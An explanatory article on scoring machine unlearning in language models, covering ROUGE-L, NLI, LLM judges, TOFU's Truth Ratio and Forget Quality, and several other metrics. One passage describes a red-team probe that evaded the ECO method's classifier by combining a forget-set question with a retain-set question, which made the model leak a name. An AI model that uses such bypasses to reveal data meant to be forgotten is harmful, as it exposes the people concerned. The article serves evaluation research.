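# Lexical and semantic scoring of unlearning in language models

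## What it means to score a forgotten answer

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen content from its training data, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model (LLM), the unwanted content might be facts about a private person, the text of a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Part of the demand for unlearning is legal, since Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their personal data. Deleting that data from an LLM is harder than deleting a row from a database, because the training texts have together shaped the model's billions of numerical weights.

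Retraining the model on everything except the unwanted text would solve the problem, but few developers would pay to do this for each request, so researchers look for cheaper methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text to make the right answer less probable. Another approach trains the model to reply "I don't know" to the sensitive questions. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between methods that aim to remove the knowledge and methods that only suppress it, and collects evidence that gradient ascent, which aims at removal, mostly suppresses. Reading a model's answers can't settle whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. It can at most show whether the model still reveals the fact, and even this is harder to measure than it sounds.

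### The test and its yardstick

Evaluators usually use two sets of question-answer pairs: a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, which it should keep. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this structure in 82 percent of them. For each question, the evaluator compares the model's output with the stored correct answer, called the reference answer.

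The output usually comes from greedy decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, so the same question gets the same answer on every run. Ren and colleagues object that greedy decoding is narrow, because a model can fail to produce the forgotten answer with it and still give that answer a high probability.

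The standard for perfect forgetting is the retrained model, a model trained without the forget set. Ren and colleagues put the goal as a formula:

p_u = argmin D(p, p\*), with p ranging over P

Here p\* is the retrained model's distribution over possible outputs, P is the set of distributions that a given unlearning method can reach, and D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The best unlearned model, p_u, is the distribution in P closest to p\*. Nobody can compute this for a commercial model, because nobody will do the retraining. Researchers can retrain on a small scale by teaching a model invented facts and then training a second copy without some of them.

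A retrained model still answers questions about people who were absent from its training data. Thaker and colleagues show this with a question from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about fictitious authors. The question asks for the name of an author born in Astana on a certain day in 1952, and the reference answer is Nikolai Abilov. The retrained model gave no name and replied, fluently but wrongly, that the author is renowned for historical fiction. By this standard, perfect forgetting looks like a confident guess rather than silence or a refusal, and a good scorer has to recognise such a guess as harmless.

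### Counting shared words

A leak is any output that reveals to a reader the fact the model was meant to forget, however the output is worded. The easiest way to look for leaks is with a lexical metric, a score computed from the words an output shares with the reference answer. Most unlearning papers that use one use ROUGE-L, which Lin published in *ROUGE* (2004) to evaluate automatic summaries.

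ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the output has n, then

- recall = LCS / m
- precision = LCS / n
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Suppose the question is what a woman in Lima does for a living, and the six-word reference answer is "She is a surgeon in Lima." The fact to forget is her profession. Four possible outputs score as follows.

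| Output | Leak? | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a teacher in Lima | no | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| She is a surgeon | yes | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| She operates on patients at a hospital | yes | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| I believe she is a surgeon in Lima, though I cannot be sure of it | yes | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The wrong answer scores higher than two of the three leaks on recall and higher than all three on F1, because only one word states the fact and ROUGE-L gives that word the same weight as "is" or "in".

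The last row shows why unlearning researchers mostly prefer recall. Models often add extra text to an answer, and Ren and colleagues explain that evaluators usually leave out precision because this text should not affect the measurement. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) still computes the score as recall, but *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports F1, which would make a long leak look more like forgetting than a short one with the same matching words. Anyone comparing ROUGE-L figures across papers has to check whether they are recall or F1.

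Lin designed the metric to score summaries, and it suits that purpose. A summary contains many facts, so the share of a human summary's words that appear in a machine's summary is a reasonable hint of how much of the content does too. Lin also allowed several references per text, because there may be several good summaries, and used the best match. An unlearning test, by contrast, typically has one reference and one fact. Even in an example from Lin's paper, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", although it swaps the killer and the victim.

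The Astana question is a less artificial example. Its reference answer has 23 words because it also describes Abilov's genre and origins. Seven of those words (the, author, born, on, is, the, genre) appear in the same order in the retrained model's ignorant reply, for a recall of 7/23, or 0.30. A model that answered only "Nikolai Abilov" would reveal everything the question asked for, but its recall would be 2/23, or 0.09.

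### Comparing meanings

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The three labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave paid annotators a photo caption and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their examples were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Annotators could use their knowledge of the world, so entailment here is looser than logical proof. It means that a sensible reader who accepts the premise will also accept the hypothesis.

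Entailment depends on direction. "She is a surgeon in Lima" entails "she is a surgeon". The reverse is labeled neutral, because a surgeon may work anywhere.

In unlearning, the direction of entailment affects which outputs count as leaks. If the output is the premise and the reference is the hypothesis, an output that adds detail to the reference still counts as a leak, but "She is a surgeon" does not, because it leaves out Lima, which the reference mentions. If the direction is reversed, "She is a surgeon" counts, but so does "She has a job", which the reference also entails but which gives the reader no useful information. Requiring entailment both ways is the usual proxy for having the same meaning. It is stricter than either direction alone, because any output that omits a detail of the reference fails, whether or not that detail was the secret.

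A second difficulty is that the label can depend on what the two texts refer to. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe one event and neutral if they may describe two. A count of leaks can ignore this ambiguity, since neither label is entailment. But entailment can also depend on reference. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York. Short answers in an unlearning test depend on context in the same way. As a premise, "Nikolai Abilov" entails nothing about who was born in Astana unless it is paired with the question.

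An NLI classifier is a neural network trained on labelled pairs, such as the 570,152 that Bowman and colleagues collected. It typically reads the premise and hypothesis together and computes one number for each of the three labels. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and the evaluator normally takes the most probable label. These classifiers make mistakes, and the human labels they are trained on are not fully reliable either. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three agreed on 98 percent of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58 percent.

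The other semantic option is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether an output gives the correct answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, gives the judge the question, the output and the reference answer.

### Two ways to be wrong

A scorer's error is a false alarm when it counts a non-leak as a leak, and a miss when it counts a leak as forgotten. "She is a teacher in Lima" has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.83, which makes it a false alarm under any sensible cut-off. "She operates on patients at a hospital" scores 0.33 and is probably a miss. Many papers average the scores without setting a cut-off, but the same errors still affect the average and are harder to spot.

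Misses and false alarms have different consequences. *Confess What You Know* (2026) follows the common convention that lower ROUGE-L recall on the forget set means better forgetting, while higher recall is better everywhere else. Every leaked answer that the scorer misses therefore improves the reported result. If a model leaks 40 answers on 100 forget-set questions and the scorer misses 25 of them with no false alarms, the evaluator reports 15 leaks, and the unlearning method looks much better than it is. A false alarm makes a sound method look leaky, which is unfair to its developers but does not expose anyone's private information.

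A lexical metric may miss retained knowledge more often for some unlearning methods than for others, which could change their ranking. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the stored wording, so a model may well keep the fact and lose the phrase. The metric would then miss most often when unlearning had changed little besides the wording. On the retain set, the same insensitivity to paraphrase lowers the method's score, because a correct answer in new words is counted as lost knowledge.

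A partial remedy is to use the retrained model's score as the target instead of zero. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this with ROUGE, so an unlearned model does better the closer its score is to the retrained model's. This removes many of the false alarms, because the retrained model's ignorant guesses also match on stray words like "the" and "is". It doesn't reduce misses, because a leak in unusual words can score 0.30 as easily as an ignorant guess can, and the two models' average scores can match even when their answers are completely different.

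### Asking and scoring

A test can wrongly indicate that a model has forgotten a fact, either because the questions did not bring the fact out or because the evaluator scored the answer wrongly when they did. Critics of unlearning benchmarks often focus on the questions. Thaker and colleagues joined the Astana question to one about an author from the retain set and put both to a model treated with ECO, a method that relies on a classifier to recognise forget-set questions. The classifier did not flag the double question, and the model named Abilov in a complete and correct sentence. A person reading that answer would see the leak at once. ROUGE-L would not clearly have caught it, because the answer's recall is 8/23, or 0.35, hardly above the 0.30 of the retrained model's ignorant reply. But a better scorer alone would not have found this leak either, because each question in the benchmark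 covers only one author.

*ShadowBench* (2026) makes a similar case with indirect questions, which avoid the name of the person or thing to be forgotten. Unlearning with negative preference optimization (a more stable relative of gradient ascent) lowered Qwen3-8B's ROUGE score on direct questions from 0.311 to 0.112, but its accuracy on indirect questions was still 64.9 percent. Here too, the remedy is to ask a wider set of questions, and a better way of comparing texts would not have solved the problem.

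Many recent evaluations change both the questions and the scorer at once. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) replaces ROUGE-style matching with an LLM judge, and it also paraphrases each forget-set question several times and keeps the worst result. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) has an LLM judge look for a readable, correct answer under adversarial conditions. These are sensible stress tests, and a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should prefer them to a word-overlap score on a single greedy answer. But if such a test finds more leaks than ROUGE-L did on the original questions, the extra leaks may come from the harder questions, the better scorer, or both, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

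To judge a scorer, one has to hold the questions and outputs fixed and change only the scoring. Lexical metrics, NLI classifiers and LLM judges all score answers the model has already given. A person could read the same answers and say whether the fact is there, so each scorer can be checked against that person's judgment. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework that brings together 16 evaluations and more than 450 model checkpoints, proposes a benchmark for the metrics themselves.

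## Word overlap on the TOFU benchmark

Many researchers test unlearning on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors that supplied the Astana question. Maini and colleagues, who released it in January 2024, invented the authors so that a model could have learned the facts from only one source. GPT-4 wrote 200 profiles of 20 question-answer pairs each, or 4,000 pairs in total. In a trial run with 50 authors and a looser prompt, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and repeatedly used "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in the book titles. A model could guess such predictable facts without learning them. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore fixed details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the book titles with words from real books.

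The experimenter first fine-tunes a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs, training it further until it can answer most of the questions. An unlearning method then has to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). A second copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the other authors, serves as the retrained model. This is practical because it doesn't require repeating the pretraining. The benchmark also has questions about real authors and general facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, to test whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge.

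Maini and colleagues score an answer by the ROUGE-L recall of the model's greedy output against the reference. They describe this as a surrogate for accuracy that tolerates slightly different phrasing. It works well on a model fresh from fine-tuning, which largely repeats the reference answers; Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 at that point. But unlearning disturbs the wording that the score depends on. Maini and colleagues noted that the same answer can be described in several ways, and that two answers with the same low ROUGE score may be very different from each other. They judged forgetting mainly by the Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. However, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, observed that most earlier studies used ROUGE as the only measure of what an unlearned model writes.

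### One question, six answers

One of TOFU's questions asks for the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. The reference answer is "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are distinguished ...". It has 21 words, counting "Yun-Hwa" as two, and only three of them (civil, engineer, unemployed) state an occupation. Here are six possible outputs, from the highest score to the lowest.

| Output | Leak? | Shared words | Recall |
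|---|---|---|---|
| The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are distinguished, with her father working as a makeup artist and her mother being a scientist | no | 18 | 0.86 |
| Her father was a civil engineer and her mother was unemployed | yes | 9 | 0.43 |
| The retrained model's answer (makeup artist and research scientist) | no | 8 | 0.38 |
| Her mother was unemployed and her father a civil engineer | yes | 5 | 0.24 |
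| Dad was a civil engineer, mum had no job | yes | 3 | 0.14 |
| I'm not certain about that | no | 0 | 0.00 |

The retrained model's answer is a real one that Yuan and colleagues print in full. The refusal is one of the stock phrases Maini and colleagues use to train models to decline. The other four are made up for illustration.

The highest score goes to an answer that is wrong about both parents. It repeats the reference sentence and changes only the jobs, so 18 of the 21 words match. "Dad was a civil engineer, mum had no job" reveals both facts but matches on only three words. No cut-off separates the leaks from the harmless answers. A cut-off low enough to catch the "Dad" answer would also flag the retrained model's guess. To let the first answer pass, the cut-off would have to be so high that every leak in the table would pass too.

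The second and fourth answers contain almost the same words, but naming the mother first cuts the score from 0.43 to 0.24 because a common subsequence has to follow the order of the reference. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) describes this problem in a version of TOFU for reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. If a model keeps its old reasoning but changes the order of the steps, ROUGE computed over the whole text can make the reasoning look forgotten.

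Much of the trouble comes from the length of the references. The prompt for GPT-4 specified "detailed and self-contained" answers, so a TOFU reference often repeats the question before adding the fact. A model that gets both of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents wrong but keeps the rest of the sentence loses only 3/21, or 0.14, in recall. With a one-word reference, recall measures only whether the output contains that word, which is much closer to what an evaluator wants. For example, the reference for the Eiffel Tower question is "Paris". Yuan and colleagues show a damaged model that places the tower in Paris and then writes "work" repeatedly. Its recall is 1, which is correct for the fact but does not reflect the damage.

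On the retain set, a model that has lost a fact can still get high recall if the reference is long. One unlearned model in the same paper wrote that Yevgeny Grimkov had published five novels, instead of the nine in the reference. It repeated the other seven words of the eight-word reference exactly and then added a list of titles, so its recall is 7/8, or 0.88.

### The score of a model that knows nothing

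The retrained model's 0.38 on the parents question is typical. A model never trained on the facts still gives answers that share many words with the references, and its average score is a floor for the test. Maini and colleagues measured this floor before fine-tuning, on samples from the full dataset, and found 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and 0.44 for Phi-1.5. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on two newer models to check whether TOFU was in either model's pretraining data, which would have made its score unusually high. They found no unusually high score. Yoon and colleagues report the score of a reasoning model before fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues report the score of a retrained model.

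| Model | What it had learned from TOFU | Questions | ROUGE-L recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | nothing | samples of all | 0.36 | Maini and colleagues |
| Phi-1.5 | nothing | samples of all | 0.44 | Maini and colleagues |
| Gemma2-9B | nothing | TOFU dataset | 0.37 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | nothing | TOFU dataset | 0.44 | Xiang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | nothing | forget set | 0.40 | Yoon and colleagues |
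| Retrained model | the other authors | forget set | 0.41 | Yuan and colleagues |

The matching words come from the question and from ordinary grammar. In the retrained model's answer about the parents, the eight shared words are "Hsiao", "Yun", "Hwa", "father", "a", "and", "her" and "mother". The name appears in the question, and almost any sentence about two parents' jobs would contain the other five words.

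Yuan and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether each of the retrained model's answers on the forget set was a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. It classified 74 percent of the answers as hallucinations, so a model can score 0.4082 while making up most of its answers. The other 26 percent are little cause for concern, since the retrained model never saw the facts and some TOFU questions invite general answers that a model could guess. For example, one question is about how Nikolai Abilov's work influenced readers of African American literature, and the reference answer credits him with a fresh, international perspective.

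The floor varies with the model and the questions. Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B had equally little information about the invented authors, yet their scores differ by 0.08. Length may be one reason, because recall doesn't penalise extra words and longer answers have more chances to match. The questions made a smaller difference for Yoon and colleagues' model, which scored 0.40 on the forget set and 0.38 on the retain set before it was trained on either. Evaluators who use a floor should therefore measure it with their own base model and questions instead of taking 0.4 from another paper.

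### Why lower is not always better

Lower ROUGE on the forget set does not always mean better forgetting. The retrained model never learned the facts and still scores 0.41, so a model that scores 0.10 cannot have forgotten more than the retrained model never knew. Something other than forgetting must explain the extra drop, and several quite different things can cause it.

One reason a score can fall below the floor is that the model refuses to answer. "I'm not certain about that" scores zero against the reference answer about the parents and reveals nothing. Yuan and colleagues prefer an unlearned model that doesn't imitate the retrained model's made-up answers, because others may believe and spread them, and the person concerned may then have to disclose the truth to correct them. On that view, a score below the floor can be a good sign if the evaluator has checked that the answers are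 refusals.

A model can also score low because it has collapsed. Maini and colleagues report that models with extremely low ROUGE scores start to output gibberish. In one of their examples, a model answered a question about Raven Marais's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The reply shares one word with the 39-word reference, so its recall is 0.03.

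An answer can also score low when it leaks a fact in words that differ from the reference answer, as the "Dad" answer did at 0.14. If a model leaked facts this way on 40 of 100 questions and guessed like the retrained model, at 0.38, on the other 60, its average would be 0.28, well below the floor despite the 40 leaks.

Two harmless answers can have very different scores. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) prints three answers to a question about another author's parents. The original model gives the reference answer, that the father is a florist and the mother a game developer. The retrained model uses the same sentence but replaces the jobs with doctor and military officer. It matches 13 of 16 words (counting the possessive "s" as a word), for a recall of 0.81. A model treated with PINT, the unlearning method that the paper proposes, answers with an actor and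 a professor of literature in a differently worded sentence. It matches nine words, for a recall of 0.56. Neither answer gives the parents' real jobs, but the lower score makes PINT look much better on this question. The reply "A florist and a game developer" would reveal both jobs and score only 0.38.

Shkabrii and colleagues allow for the floor by rescaling the average score, so that the original model gets 0 for forgetting and the retrained model gets 1:

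forgetting = (s_original − s) / (s_original − s_retrained)

Here s is the unlearned model's ROUGE score, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Suppose the original model scores 0.98 and the retrained model 0.41. An unlearned model that scores 0.60 has then moved (0.98 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.41), or 67 percent, of the way from the original model's score to the retrained model's. Because of the cap, a method neither gains nor loses by scoring below the retrained model, so one that produces gibberish only on the forget set still gets full marks for forgetting.

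No adjustment to the average can reveal that a model recites some answers and refuses others. A model could recite 40 of 100 reference answers word for word and refuse the other 60 questions in words that never match the reference answers. Its average recall would be 0.40, almost exactly that of a retrained model that knows none of the facts. Checking the individual scores would expose this model, because 40 of them would be 1 and the rest 0, but it would miss a model that leaks the answers in its own words.

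Exact Memorization, another measure that Shkabrii and colleagues use, has the same problem. It gives the model the true text up to each point and records how often the model predicts the next token correctly. In their simplified nine-token version of the florist answer, the unlearned model gets "florist", "game" and "developer" wrong and still scores 6/9, or 0.67. Their baseline for the measure, which draws the true next token at random from the forget set, is only about 0.01 on TOFU. This baseline is much easier to beat than ROUGE's floor, because a model trained on English can predict "mother" after "and his" without any information about the family.

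### Copying a text and knowing a fact

The case for word overlap is strongest for protected text. If a publisher complains that a model prints pages of a novel, unlearning has to remove the wording. A plot summary in other words should score low because it doesn't reproduce that wording. Word overlap also suits long passages better than short answers. Two unrelated passages will share some common words in the same order, but a continuation that matches several hundred words of a novel almost completely is very unlikely to be an accident.

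MUSE, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, tests for copying in this way. In its news setting, the model has to unlearn 889 BBC articles. In its books setting, it has to unlearn four of the seven Harry Potter books while keeping what it learned from a fan wiki about them. According to Shkabrii and colleagues, the evaluator in the verbatim test gives the model the start of a passage it was supposed to forget, lets it continue, and compares the result with the real text. Because the test measures copying, a low score for a reworded continuation is not an error.

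MUSE tests knowledge separately, with questions about the forgotten texts. Shkabrii and colleagues also score this test with ROUGE-L, but they use F1 where TOFU uses recall. The case for word overlap no longer holds here, because a reader can learn what an article reported from any wording. F1 doesn't fix this. On the parents question, it gives 0.84 to the wrong answer that reuses the reference's sentence and 0.20 to the "Dad" leak.

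The two tests can lead to different verdicts on the same method. On the news articles, PINT reduced verbatim copying to the retrained model's level while keeping 91 percent of the original model's utility (its score on questions about other articles). Gradient ascent did so while keeping 83 percent. On the knowledge test, with every method compared, the model lost at least a third of its utility before it answered as poorly as the retrained model. It seems to be easier to stop a model from reciting an article than to make it forget what the article reported. An evaluator who ran only the verbatim test could fairly answer the publisher's complaint, but would learn little about whether a person named in the news could rely on the model not to reveal what the articles reported about them.

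### Overlap in a competition and in current papers

SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning competition, used two lexical measures. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Dosajh and Sanghi, 2025), which describes the fourth-placed entry, reports that teams had to unlearn invented stories, short biographies of invented people with details such as phone and Social Security numbers, and real documents from the model's training data. Each type of material had a sentence-completion test, scored by ROUGE-L, and a question-answering test, scored by exact match, which gives credit only when the output is identical to the reference.

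Exact match suits phone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit is useless and there are few ways to rephrase a correct one. Exact match produces hardly any false alarms, and it would give the first answer in the table above a zero. But it would also give all three leaks in the table a zero, so for facts that can be reworded, it misses even more leaks than ROUGE-L does.

The organisers wanted models to behave as if they had trained only on the retain set, but their formula doesn't quite measure that. It subtracts each forget-set score from one, so the ideal is no overlap. If ignorant guesses overlapped with the competition's references as much as they do on TOFU, a perfect imitation of the retrained model would get about 0.6 on sentence completion, and a model that wrote gibberish there would get nearly 1. The retain-set scores offer some protection, because the formula takes the harmonic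 mean of all 12 scores (three kinds of text, two tests, two sets), which is zero if any of them is zero. The 7-billion-parameter model treated with gradient ascent got exactly zero, most likely because it had also stopped giving correct answers on the retain set. The harmonic mean doesn't penalise a method that garbles only its answers on the forget set.

Xiang and colleagues objected that lexical measures miss leaks phrased in different words, and they switched to an entailment-based score. ROUGE-L agreed with their human annotators on only about two thirds of the answers. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark metrics are imperfect proxies, and they also test whether someone could recover the forgotten tokens from the model's internal states. But they still use ROUGE-L recall to measure forgetting in their main comparison of PINT with six other methods on TOFU, and this score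 favours any method that changes how a fact is phrased without removing it from the model.

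## Answer probability and the Truth Ratio

ROUGE-L depends on what the model happens to write. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities has another option, which is to feed in the reference answer and compute how likely the model was to produce it. Maini and colleagues built this into TOFU:

answer probability = P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here q is the question, a is the reference answer and |a| is its length in tokens. P(a | q) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The exponent corrects for length. If each token of a ten-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.35, and taking the tenth root gives 0.9 again. The score is therefore the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is how *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines it. *OpenUnlearning*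 prints the formula without the exponent.

The exponent also makes the score easy to mistake for the answer's full probability. A 20-token answer that scores 0.5 has a full probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

### Right answers against wrong ones

Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. For the Truth Ratio, Maini and colleagues therefore replaced that sentence with a paraphrase by GPT-4 and compared it with five wrong answers in the same format. One TOFU question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer puts "Romance" at the end instead. With ã for the paraphrase and â for a wrong answer,

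Truth Ratio = (mean of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the five wrong answers) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

A ratio well below 1 means the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means it assigns them similar probabilities. A higher ratio is better on the forget set.

Later papers invert the ratio. *OpenUnlearning* divides the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, so a high value means the model still has the knowledge. A TOFU ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.80 in this version. *OpenUnlearning* also attributes to the TOFU paper a variant that takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, but the TOFU paper's formula is the plain ratio above. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* also uses the inverted form, with the correct answer in place of TOFU's paraphrase.

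Even with a fixed formula, a single Truth Ratio value means little, because the length correction moves the ratio towards 1. Suppose the right and wrong answers have n tokens each and differ in only one, which has probability 0.9 in the right answer and 0.001 in the wrong one. If the other tokens are equally likely in both, the ratio is (0.001/0.9)^(1/n). This is 0.51 for ten tokens and 0.71 for 20, although the model assigns the right token 900 times the probability of the wrong one in both cases.

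### Forget Quality

Maini and colleagues compute the Truth Ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and test whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution. They prefer the Truth Ratio to plain probability for this test because two retrained models that differ only in their random seed can give the same answers different probabilities.

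The test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget Quality is the p-value for D, roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were the same. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. The test gives sensible results in clear cases. The p-value was 0.87 for two models trained on 90 and 95 percent of the authors, compared on questions that neither had seen, and about 2 × 10^-19 for a model trained on everything compared with a retrained one.

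The four simple unlearning methods in the TOFU paper did badly by this standard. None reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when forgetting two authors, and on larger forget sets the models that scored well had become unusable.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with few questions the test can find only large ones. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 on 40 questions and about 2 × 10^-7 on 400, so the same failure to forget could pass on TOFU's smallest forget set and fail on its largest. Maini and colleagues warn that a broken model that produces gibberish can also pass, because it may assign similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which makes its ratios resemble the retrained model's. They rely on a separate measure of the model's usefulness to detect such models.

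### One fact, many wordings

All of these scores share a more basic problem. A model can state a fact in many ways, so the probability that it reveals the fact is a sum:

P(fact | q) = sum of P(w | q) over every output w that states the fact

Answer probability covers one term of this sum and the Truth Ratio covers another. Unlearning can shrink both terms while the sum barely changes. The constructed example below has three wordings of the same fact and uses full probabilities, because length-corrected ones can't be added.

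| Wording | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase A | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase B | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| The fact, in any wording | at least 0.66 | at least 0.51 |

The model used to give the reference answer 60 times in 100 and now gives it once, but it still reveals the fact more than half the time, mostly in other wordings. An evaluator who looks only at the reference wording will miss this and report that unlearning worked very well.

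The Truth Ratio might detect this, depending on which paraphrase GPT-4 wrote. Suppose that every answer has ten tokens and each wrong answer has a probability of one in a million. If paraphrase A is stored, the ratio goes from 0.34 to 0.27, which correctly shows that the model still favours the truth. If paraphrase B is stored, the same model's ratio goes from 0.40 to 0.79, which looks like substantial forgetting.

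Nobody can list every wording of a fact. An evaluator could estimate the total probability of all wordings directly by sampling many answers and counting those that state the fact, but would then need a scorer that recognises the fact in any wording.

Filler words can cause the opposite error. Suppose one token in a ten-token answer carries the fact. If unlearning lowers the probability of each of the other nine tokens to 0.30 and leaves the fact token at 0.95, the answer probability is 0.34. If it instead lowers the fact token to 0.01 and leaves the others at 0.95, the answer probability is 0.60. A model that is only unsure of the phrasing therefore appears to have forgotten more than one that has lost the fact.

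### Exact memorization and extraction strength

Two other metrics also start from the reference answer but check which tokens the model would choose, ignoring how probable they are. One is exact memorization, which stayed at 0.67 in the florist example although the model had lost the facts:

exact memorization = (number of i for which the most likely token after q, a_1, …, a_(i−1) is a_i) / |a|

Exact memorization counts a token only if it is the model's most likely prediction. If the true token's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.45 and another token's rises to 0.50, the true token no longer counts as memorized, although the model would still produce it almost half the time when sampling.

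Shkabrii and colleagues prove that exact memorization can exceed their guessing baseline only if the model's internal state carries information about the next token. Their method, PINT, is designed to remove that information. But the proof treats all tokens alike, and a model whose internal state contained no information about the next token could not write a grammatical sentence about the forgotten person. The baseline is therefore a poor target for a model that should lose a few facts but still write fluent English.

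Extraction strength measures how much of the answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest by itself:

extraction strength = 1 − k / |a|

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces the remainder exactly. A model that recites the whole answer from the question alone scores 1, and a model that never completes it scores 0.

Extraction strength requires exact completion, so a model that reveals a secret can score lower than one that has forgotten it. In the earlier example, "She is a surgeon in Lima", each word counts as a token and the profession is the secret. Given "She is a", one model continues with "surgeon from Lima". This reveals the profession, but the model matches the reference only after the evaluator supplies five of the six words, so it scores 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. Another model has forgotten the profession but completes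 "She is a surgeon" with "in Lima", so it scores 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. *Learning What to Forget* calls extraction strength a conservative lower bound on memorization and warns that a low score does not certify forgetting. Even "lower bound" overstates what the score shows about whether the secret remains, since the second model scored 0.33 on words that were not secret.

### Scoring only the core tokens

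Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed the filler problem in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* with DCUE, a metric that leaves the filler out. They had GPT-4o mini turn each reference answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and then list the words that belong in the blank. The tokens of those words are the core tokens. In a manual check of 200 extractions from the forget set, 97 percent were correct, and three other language models did about as well.

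DCUE then collects the probabilities of the core tokens and compares two models' distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, as Forget Quality does. It differs in not needing a retrained model. The comparison is with the original open-source model, from before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the retain set also changes how a model answers questions it has never seen, so Miao and colleagues measure that change on a separate set of validation questions and subtract it:

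corrected gap = gap on the forget set − min(gap on the validation set, gap on the forget set)

If the gap is 0.30 on the forget set and 0.25 on the validation set, only the 0.05 difference counts against the unlearned model. This shortcut gave a clearly different result from a real retrained model in one of 200 simulated comparisons with Phi-1.5 and in none with Llama-2-7B.

DCUE got perfect marks in their comparison with nine existing metrics, but one of the tests was easy. They checked whether a metric reflects the degree of forgetting using only the two extremes, a model that had unlearned nothing and a retrained one, and Forget Quality also scored perfectly on this test. Removing the core-token step from DCUE did not change its accuracy here, but it made the score less stable after further, unrelated fine-tuning (stability fell from 1.0 to 0.84 on Phi-1.5). Their experiments therefore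 support using core tokens to steady the measurement. The more intuitive claim, that core tokens separate partial forgetting from a change of phrasing, still needs a test on partly unlearned models.

They also report that Forget Quality is unstable. After they made a retrained Phi-1.5 unlearn other data, its p-value fell from 1 to 0.37. This is a large drop on their scale, but both values are well above 0.05, so the conclusion would not change.

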